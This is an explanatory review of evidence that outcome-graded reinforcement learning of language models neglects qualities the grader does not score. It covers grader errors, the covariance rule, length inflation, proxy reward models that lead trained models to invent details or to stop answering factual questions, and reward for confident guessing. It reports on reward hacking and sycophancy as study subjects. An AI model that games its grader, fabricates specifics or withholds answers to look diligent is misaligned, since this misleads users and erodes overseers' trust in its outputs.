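# Evidence that outcome-graded training neglects unmeasured qualities of work

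## What outcome-graded training is and what counts as neglect

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by probabilities that depend on the text so far. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text (pretraining), then change its behavior so that it answers questions, writes working code or declines certain requests (post-training). Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a piece of work, a grader gives that work a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring work more probable. Training is outcome-graded when the reward depends only on the finished output, not on how the model produced it.

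The method is popular because grading work takes less effort than demonstrating it. If a test suite can sort good attempts from bad ones, nobody has to write solutions to a thousand programming problems. But a test suite scores whether code runs correctly, and the people who work with the code also care whether they can read it and change it later. Readability is then an unmeasured quality, meaning a property that users value and the grader does not score. Economists have a similar concern about people, described in the multitask model, where paying for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. We can examine the problem more directly in a language model, because the training step is simple enough to write down and follow.

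### Graders

The simplest grader is a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes the best-known case. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, where a rule compared it with the answer key. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The model also earned an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between set tags, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A reward computed by a program is called a verifiable reward, and *Tulu 3* (2024), by Lambert and colleagues, named training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

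Grading programs make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were identical in value to the reference answer. Test suites tend to err by accepting incorrect code. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an attacker program found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Such errors affect how well a grader measures correctness, which is its intended target, but even a test suite without them would not measure readability.

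Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers collect pairs of answers, have a person or another model pick the better one in each pair, and train a reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human preferences is called RLHF. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. It kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset so that the reward model would not score answers higher just for being long. DeepSeek still used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because more steps tended to produce reward hacking, in which the score rises without the work improving.

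Grading with a rubric falls somewhere between using an answer key and using a reward model. A second language model judges each response against a written list of criteria. The template in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls, and gives each a weight. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge scores each criterion 0 or 1, and the reward is the unweighted average. Rubric scores are often combined with other measures. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the rubric score makes up half the reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and use of search. A rubric can measure readability by including it as a criterion, but it cannot include everything, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training still optimises the model to pass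 the rubric rather than to meet the aim behind it. Gupta and Joshi report a result that supports this. After training with a strong judge that made few marking errors, judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained base model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

### One group-relative step

Most open reasoning models are now trained with a group-relative method called GRPO. For a task such as writing a function that reads dates from a file, the current model writes eight programs and the grader runs tests on each. If four pass and get a reward of 1, and four fail and get 0, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, 0.5, from every reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, also 0.5. Each passing program then has a score of +1 and each failing one −1. The algorithm changes the model's parameters to make programs with positive scores more probable and programs with negative scores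 less probable. A cap on the size of each change, and usually a penalty for drifting from a reference model, keep the steps small. DeepSeek's run drew 16 samples for each of 32 questions per step and lasted 10,400 steps.

Only differences in outcome within the group affect training. If two of the eight programs pass, the numbers become +1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare. If all eight pass, every number is zero and the task contributes nothing to training, however much the programs differ in other respects.

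The score also applies to the whole program, so the update makes every part of a passing program more probable, including the variable names and pointless comments as well as the line that got the dates right. This is how training can change a quality that nobody scored.

### The covariance rule

Which way it moves depends on the company it keeps. Write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of producing output y, R(y) for the reward, and s for the strength of training. An idealised picture of the trained model is

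pₛ(y) = p₀(y) · exp(sR(y)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Training, in this picture, multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that the optimum of each round of group-relative training with a 0/1 reward has this form, on the assumption that the model can represent any distribution whatever.

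Now take any quality q, such as a readability score from 1 to 5. Its average under the trained model is

Eₛ[q] = Σ q(y) · p₀(y) · exp(sR(y)) / Z(s).

Differentiate with respect to s. The numerator contributes Eₛ[qR]. The denominator also depends on s, and contributes −Eₛ[q]·Eₛ[R]. So

d/ds Eₛ[q] = Eₛ[qR] − Eₛ[q]·Eₛ[R] = Covₛ(q, R).

At the start of training, the average of an unmeasured quality q changes at the rate Cov(q, R), its covariance with the reward R over the model's current outputs. Training therefore raises q if it goes with higher reward and lowers q if it goes with lower reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this first-order rule and an exact version for any strength of training, in order to study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief.

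In the earlier example, eight programs are equally probable, and four pass and four fail. If the passing programs score 3, 5, 3 and 5 for readability and the failing ones score 4 each, the average of q is 4, the average of R is 0.5, and the average of the product qR is 16/8 = 2. The covariance is 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, so training does not push readability up or down.

Suppose instead that the passing programs score 2, 3, 3 and 4 and the failing ones 5 each. This is plausible, since a short, tidy program may fail because it ignores awkward cases. Average readability is still 4, but the average of qR is now 12/8 = 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and readability falls. At s = 1 the formula gives an average of about 3.54. As s grows, the average falls toward 3, the mean of the passing programs, but no further, because training here only shifts weight from failing programs to passing ones.

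A clean passing program and a messy passing program earn the same reward, so training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves that, in general, reweighting by reward does not alter the mix among outputs with equal rewards. In the zero-covariance case, the model ends up passing nearly every time but still writes the 3s and the 5s in equal numbers, so training has made its code neither cleaner nor messier.

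The rule is approximate because every output comes from the same parameters, so an update on one answer also shifts the model's answers to other prompts. Tomihari (2026) works out this effect in detail in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, examined how well the rule holds up in real training. They noticed that it is related to the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection for one trait also changes others. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and, in every run, rewarded only correct answers. Each question included a suggested answer from another person, and the share of correct suggestions varied across runs from 10% to 90%. The questions had four options, so following the suggestions earned more reward than guessing only when they were right more than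 25% of the time. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, were hardly swayed.

Soubki and colleagues also added up the covariances over training, and the sum came within 0.033 of the measured change. But they computed the covariance with the actual change in each output's probability, so the sum is closer to an accounting of the change than a forecast of it. Shapira and colleagues did make a forecast in their sign test. For each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they then took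 fresh samples and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Keeping the best of several samples is selection without any training, so the test supports the selection part of the explanation but doesn't show what shared parameters add.

The rule applies only to things the model already does at least sometimes, because it depends on a covariance over current outputs. If the model never writes a clean program, training has no clean program to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) likewise ties the success of such training to how much probability the base model already gives to the desired behaviour. The covariance also changes as the outputs change, and when rewards can take many values, a few outputs with extreme scores can reverse its sign once training is strong.

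### Three meanings of neglect

People who complain that training neglects a quality may mean that the quality declines (for example, the trained model's code is less readable than the starting model's), that it stays the same while the score rises, or that it improves more slowly than the score. Under the rule, these correspond to negative, zero, and weakly positive covariance.

Decline, standstill and lag should prompt different remedies and different levels of alarm. A decline means that users lose something they had. A standstill means that the benefit is narrower than the score suggests, which is as much a problem with how the model is advertised as with how it was trained. Lag is the hardest to establish because pass rates and readability scores have no common scale, so a rise from 4.0 to 4.2 in readability can't be compared with a rise from 50% to 90% in pass rate. A claim of lag is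 meaningful only with an audit measure, meaning an independent measure of the same work that played no part in the training, and some idea of how far the quality could have risen under a different reward.

When the grader is faulty, even correctness can decline or stop improving. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who planted a flaw in the grader for simple arithmetic tasks. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. When it favoured answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The same kind of failure also happens by accident. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

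DeepSeek's first reasoning model is difficult to classify. Its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, which looks like neglect. But calling this a decline would require knowing how the base model's answers read before training, and DeepSeek attributes the mixing partly to the base model's multilingual training text.

### Ranking the evidence

The weakest evidence is a gap between test scores and quality in finished models. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reject a lot of AI-written code that passes its tests, which shows that the score overstates the quality. But we can infer almost nothing about the cause from this gap, because the model may have learned to write such code from human programmers before outcome-graded training began.

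A trend across models is somewhat better evidence. If newer models have had more outcome-graded training and also have a wider gap, the training may have caused it. But newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and much else, and their training combines methods whose effects are hard to separate. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek built its 2026 model by training separate experts for different domains with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then training a single model to imitate more than ten of them.

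Comparing checkpoints, copies of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning, removes most of those differences. But it doesn't show whether the content of the reward caused a change or whether any training of that sort would have had the same effect. In a result that Gupta and Joshi discuss, researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, against 29.1 with correct rewards. The cause is still unknown, though one suspicion is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Someone who compared only the checkpoints from before and after training would have attributed most of that gain to the grader.

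The best evidence comes from training the same starting model twice, with the same tasks and settings but different rewards, and applying an audit measure to both results. The choice of second reward determines what the experiment can show. Comparing a test-based reward with a random one isolates what the tests contribute. Comparing it with a reward that combines tests and a readability score shows how the score affects both readability and performance. DeepSeek made this second kind of comparison when it added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. The reasoning became easier to read, and performance dropped slightly.

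Such experiments are expensive, so researchers mostly run them on small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Results also vary between model families. The random rewards that improved the Qwen model did little for models from other families and made some of them worse. A well-controlled experiment on one small Qwen model may therefore identify a cause correctly but be a poor guide to the size of the effect in the systems people use.

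## Length, formatting and displays of effort

If the preferred answer in a reward model's training pairs is usually a little longer, the reward model can fit the pairs fairly well by scoring longer answers higher, without learning what made the preferred answers better. A language model's longer outputs then tend to receive higher reward, so by the covariance rule, training will make its outputs longer.

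### A reward for length alone

Early users of RLHF noticed that answers grew longer during training, and mostly attributed this to a quirk of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). They used PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplifies. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (fragments of text) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

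"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" separated the effect of length from other changes by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total gain in reward appeared within bands, and the other 98% came from answers moving to longer bands. The within-band share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

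They then threw out the reward model and used a formula instead:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

Here L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. The reward depends only on the answer's length and falls as that length moves away from L. A panel of language-model judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained with the real reward model. With the length-only reward the figure was 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack, compared with 63% and 58% with the real reward model.

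Since judges may themselves favour long answers, Singhal and colleagues also drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model rewarded for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. So training for length had also changed something else that the judges preferred. The penalty for drifting from the starting model seems to matter, because without it answers on RLCD became even longer but their win rate fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty rules out easy ways to lengthen an answer, such as repetition, so the model adds detail instead.

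The result is stronger evidence against the reward models than against length, because a learned grader did little better than a word count. On WebGPT, the standard reward model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced its training pairs so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

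Those were small reward models from 2023, but the pattern persists with much better ones. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against a Skywork reward model from 2025. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and a judge model's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. They then repeated the training with one change, multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Answers then averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8. Since both runs had the same starting model, prompts and reward model, we can be fairly confident that the extra 1,165 tokens per answer in the first run did not help raise the score.

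### Length that comes from the algorithm

Answers can also get longer when length doesn't affect the grade. In the DeepSeek run described earlier, the reward depended only on the final answer and its format, yet responses got longer throughout training. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed to a more mundane cause, which is that GRPO, as first published, divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. Suppose two correct answers each score +1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 400. Training pushes each token up by 0.01 in the short answer and by 0.0025 in the long one, so it reinforces the short answer more strongly. If both answers are wrong and score −1, training pushes their tokens down by the same amounts, so it discourages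 the long answer less. The division therefore favours short answers when the model is right and long answers when it is wrong. It also departs from the idealised picture, in which two outputs with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities.

Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the group's standard deviation, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with both the original method and the corrected one. In both runs, answers got longer as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under the original method. The corrected method also produced much shorter wrong answers at about the same accuracy. So part of the growth accompanied better results, and part came from how the update was calculated. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the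 published formula for PPO doesn't contain it.

Other researchers agree on the mechanism but not on how large its effect is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers writes longer outputs than one trained only on right answers, as this account predicts. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a model's answers tend to get shorter if it is usually right and longer if it is usually wrong. It describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within a step, and larger in GSPO, a later variant that clips updates a whole response at a time.

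Longer answers over a training run are therefore weak evidence about the grader unless we know how the algorithm treats length. The doubling that Li and colleagues measured probably came from the reward model, since the training objective they give does not divide by length.

### Two reward models and the habits they produced

Length is only one of the features a reward model may overrate. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) set out to find the others and to measure how much of a trained model's apparent improvement those features account for. In economics, rent-seeking means earning income by exploiting the rules instead of producing something of value.

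The study's stand-in for true quality is the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which it calls the gold reward. Judge models from an unrelated family agreed with the gold reward on about 85% to 86% of answer pairs. Wang and colleagues then trained much smaller reward models, the proxies, on pairs that the gold reward had ranked. They built one proxy on a Qwen model and another on a Llama model, and limited the Qwen proxy's training data until both picked the better answer 79.8% of the time. Because of this matching, if the two proxies produce different habits, we can't explain it by saying that one was the better grader overall.

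They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against each proxy for 600 steps, and ran every combination three times. Every ten steps, they used both the proxy and the gold reward to score new answers to the same 500 prompts. The gold reward did not influence training in these runs, so it serves as an audit measure.

To summarise the result they define a capture index,

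capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward),

with both gains in standard deviations. Suppose that training raises the proxy reward by 2.0 and the gold reward by 1.2. The index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4, so the gold reward does not back 40% of the apparent gain. If training continues and the proxy gain reaches 2.5 while the gold gain stays at 1.2, the index rises only to 0.52, even though none of the last half point is backed. Because the index averages over the whole run, it understates how bad the late stages are.

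At the end of training the index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen models and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama models. In the one run that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, and the gold reward levelled off around step 370. Across their runs the gold reward never ended more than about 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. By this measure, overall quality first lagged behind the score and then levelled off without declining. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits how far training can go.

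A flat average can hide large changes in particular behaviours. Researchers removed one feature at a time from the finished answers, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and scored the answers again to see which features earned unbacked reward. Formatting, such as headings and bullet points, accounted for 35% of the unbacked reward when the Qwen model was trained against the Qwen proxy. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of outside resources for about 5%. Length was associated with between 14% and 30%, depending on the combination of model and proxy. Its share was largest for the Qwen model under the Llama proxy, where answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

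Formatting and length together explain at most half of the unbacked reward, so Wang and colleagues also tested claims of knowledge in the models' answers. They asked 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. An honest answer to a question about a nonexistent item is that the model can't verify it. The table gives the results.

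| Model | Proxy used in training | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting model) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (starting model) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

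The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and models trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and models trained against it mostly stopped answering factual questions and explained how to look up the answer instead. Neither proxy could check facts, and the two were equally accurate on ordinary pairs, so the difference in the models' behavior must come from what each proxy rewarded.

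The starting models already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, so the Qwen proxy strengthened a tendency that earlier training had produced. The change under the Llama proxy was far bigger. The Llama model's share of factual questions answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%, although it also invented much less.

Before training, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, so the direction of the change was predictable. The result for sycophancy was predictable too. Neither proxy gave much more or less reward to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion, and the models' tendency to do so hardly changed, as the covariance rule predicts for a covariance near zero. The Llama proxy's scoring of invented details was harder to predict. It scored inventions and honest uncertainty the same on the starting Qwen model's answers, and scored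 inventions about half a standard deviation lower only after training had changed the answers. Testing the proxy on the starting model's outputs would therefore not have revealed the difference.

The models in this experiment were very small, and the gold reward is itself a learned model with its own errors. To see whether larger models behave similarly, Wang and colleagues examined three public model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. During training on preference pairs, the share of answers with heavy formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points. It then stayed flat through the final stage, which uses verifiable rewards. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, so it isn't strictly reinforcement learning. A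 comparison of checkpoints also can't prove that the preferences caused the change. Still, because formatting rose in one stage and not the next in all three series, it is hard to attribute the rise to post-training in general. We would also expect formatting to stay flat when the rewards come from programs that ignore it.

### Scores written by hand

When a developer writes the scoring rule by hand, researchers know what it favours and can more easily see how a model ends up satisfying it. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. During training the reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a separate measure of correctness stayed near zero. On new questions, the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy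 fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

The flat correctness line makes the outcome look milder than it was. The measure gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero. The length limit offers a simple explanation for the missing answers. The reward kept rising up to about 308 words, but Sahoo and Shenk cut off every response at 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, so responses were cut off before they reached it. They acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, and rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would settle it.

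*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) describes a much more serious attempt to measure the quality of an AI tutor's teaching plans. Each plan has five activities, and the tutor makes five choices for each activity, such as how much support to give. The measure scores each choice from −1 to +1 by how well it matches what learning theory recommends for that student, then averages all 25 scores. An open model fine-tuned to correct the tutor's weakest plans raised the average score on those cases from +0.05 to +0.42. But the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans were which, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Their ratings of unaltered plans stayed the same.

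This happens because the averaging doesn't account for changes in the student between the first activity and the fifth. If one level of support scores best for the first activity, it also scores best for the other four, and any variation lowers the total. The tuned model repeated the best-scoring choices in every plan. The educators objected, since a student who is learning needs different help by the fifth activity. The model was fine-tuned on corrected examples, not trained with reinforcement learning, so the result is little evidence of how fast outcome-graded training would find such a solution. It does show that a measure can be reasonable for describing existing plans even if no teacher would want the plan that scores best on it.

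### Penalties on length

If a reward model favours long answers, developers can subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when they do. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times.

The penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 even though it got more answers wrong. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, as the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Without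 the penalty, all three measures stayed at the level of the starting model. The runs differed only in λ, so the penalty caused these changes.

A length penalty can make a model sound more certain because expressing doubt takes words. At λ = 8, a 25-token sentence of caveats lowers the reward by 2 points. Even without a length penalty, reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers and tested whether five reward models still preferred them to wrong answers. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

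Lamparth and colleagues call the shift from one bias to another reward bias substitution, and they prove something about when it happens. Imagine a reward that adds up three features of an answer: length, an irrelevant second feature such as confident tone, and true quality. A developer removes length from the sum. In the simplified setting of their proof, where the features follow bell curves, the average of any other feature in the trained model then changes by

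−s · Cov(feature, length),

where s is the strength of training, as before, and the covariance is over the starting model's outputs. With s = 1 and a covariance of 0.5 between quality and length, removing the reward for length lowers quality by 0.5. With a covariance of −0.5 it raises quality by the same amount. And if longer answers tend to sound less confident, the trained model will sound more confident than it would have without the correction.

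A benchmark for reward models uses a fixed set of answers and does not include what the trained model writes. The reward, the correction and the benchmark can therefore be identical whether the correction worked, moved the problem elsewhere or lowered quality, and the benchmark score cannot show which happened. Lamparth and colleagues recommend sampling from the trained model and measuring features that the correction did not target. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out that the problem had moved, and that in five of them true quality fell in at least one setting.

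In the rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues found that the gold reward rose slightly with answer length in the Qwen models and fell with it in the Llama models. They guess that the Qwen models elaborate and the Llama models pad. They tried a length penalty only on a Qwen model. It did harm, as the formula predicts, and the rate at which judges preferred the trained model to the starting one fell from 66.6% to 60.4%. Occasional checks against the gold reward raised that rate instead.

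Some of the harm may come from the way developers usually apply the penalty. When they subtract points for length, a model can earn reward by being brief whether or not the answer is any good. Li and colleagues found that task performance fell at every penalty weight they tried. Their alternative multiplies the reward by

1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group),

where α sets the strength. An answer that earns no reward gains nothing by being short, and a good answer gains the most. This kept Qwen3-8B's answers near their original length while its chat scores rose. It may well avoid the losses that Lamparth and colleagues saw, but Li and colleagues tested their chat models on judged quality and length, and not on stated confidence or factual recall.

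### When longer answers are better

In mathematics, answers are right or wrong, so we can check directly whether extra length helps. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model using ordinary GRPO with a reward for correct answers. On the hard AIME 2024 problems, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1% while responses shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens. On the easier MATH500 problems, responses grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, but accuracy stayed at 92.1%.

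A strict length limit reduces accuracy most on hard problems. When Li and colleagues trained a smaller reasoning model with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, its AIME accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 41.0% without the cap. On MATH500, the capped model used a quarter of the tokens and lost less than one point. Longer responses are worthwhile when a problem needs many steps, and no single limit suits both sets.

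Chat questions have no answer key, so researchers need a judge, and the judge may favour length too. AlpacaEval, a common test of chat models, uses a judge model to compare the tested model's answers with a baseline's and reports how often the tested model wins. Developers found that they could raise this rate by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. The corrected score estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the correction brings the test closer to human votes, though human voters may also have some preference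 for length.

Correcting for length can reverse a result. Li and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B in the same way as the 8-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard without length control, but fell from 40.1 to 33.9 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, where its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. The two tests use different prompts, so length may not explain the whole contrast. Qwen3-8B improved on both, rising from 50.2 to 53.5 on the length-controlled test. When Li and colleagues restrained length during training, the length-controlled scores rose to 44.1 for the smaller model and 55.8 for the larger one. So training with the reward model did improve both models' answers, but the smaller model's extra length had more than cancelled out the gain.

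Newer reward models can also be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480, then tested how often reward models still preferred them to wrong answers. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long answers, chose it less often. Yet a reward model that doesn't favour length on one set of answers may still lengthen another model's answers. The gold reward in the rent-seeking study, an average of two reward models, preferred the shorter answer in 55.6% of pairs, but one of those two models doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

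Even a length-controlled score depends partly on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested a single model that could write to a requested length, changing only the length requested. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29%. The paper argues that many questions have no correct length until the user says how much they want to read, and proposes putting a word limit in the instruction and testing whether the model keeps to it.

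## Confident tone, guessing and honesty

A reward model that gives confident answers higher scores, or a penalty on length, can make a model sound more certain than it should. A program that compares answers with a key ignores tone, but it can still train a model to guess because of how it scores "I don't know".

### What "I don't know" is worth

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even if the question is a stranger's birthday and a blind guess is right about once in 365 times.

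Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring is why models still state plausible falsehoods after post-training. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering when an error costs 3 points, and loses 1 point on average when an error costs 9. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess freely when errors cost nothing and hold back when they are expensive.

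One paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model score replies to real user requests from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still lead the judge to score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1 point, it would average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When the researchers instructed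 both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

These results are about how tests score finished models, so they don't show what training on such scores does. Kalai and colleagues also trace the origin of guessing to pretraining. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that fits the text well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Outcome-graded training can then make guessing more common by discouraging abstention. Suppose a model responds to one question eight times, abstaining twice and guessing six times, and one guess is right. The guesses score 1/6 on average and the abstentions score 0, so a group-relative training step moves probability from abstaining to guessing.

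### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also give a confidence level with its answer. The model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and the same holds at other confidence levels. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often had to answer without enough evidence.

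One training run rewarded only correct answers. The other also had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and what happened.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 1, its reward is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.2. If it states 0.6, the rewards are 0.84 and −0.36, which average 0.36. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability p, and it is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

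Damani and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence.

| Training task | Reward | Accuracy on that task | Calibration error on that task | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
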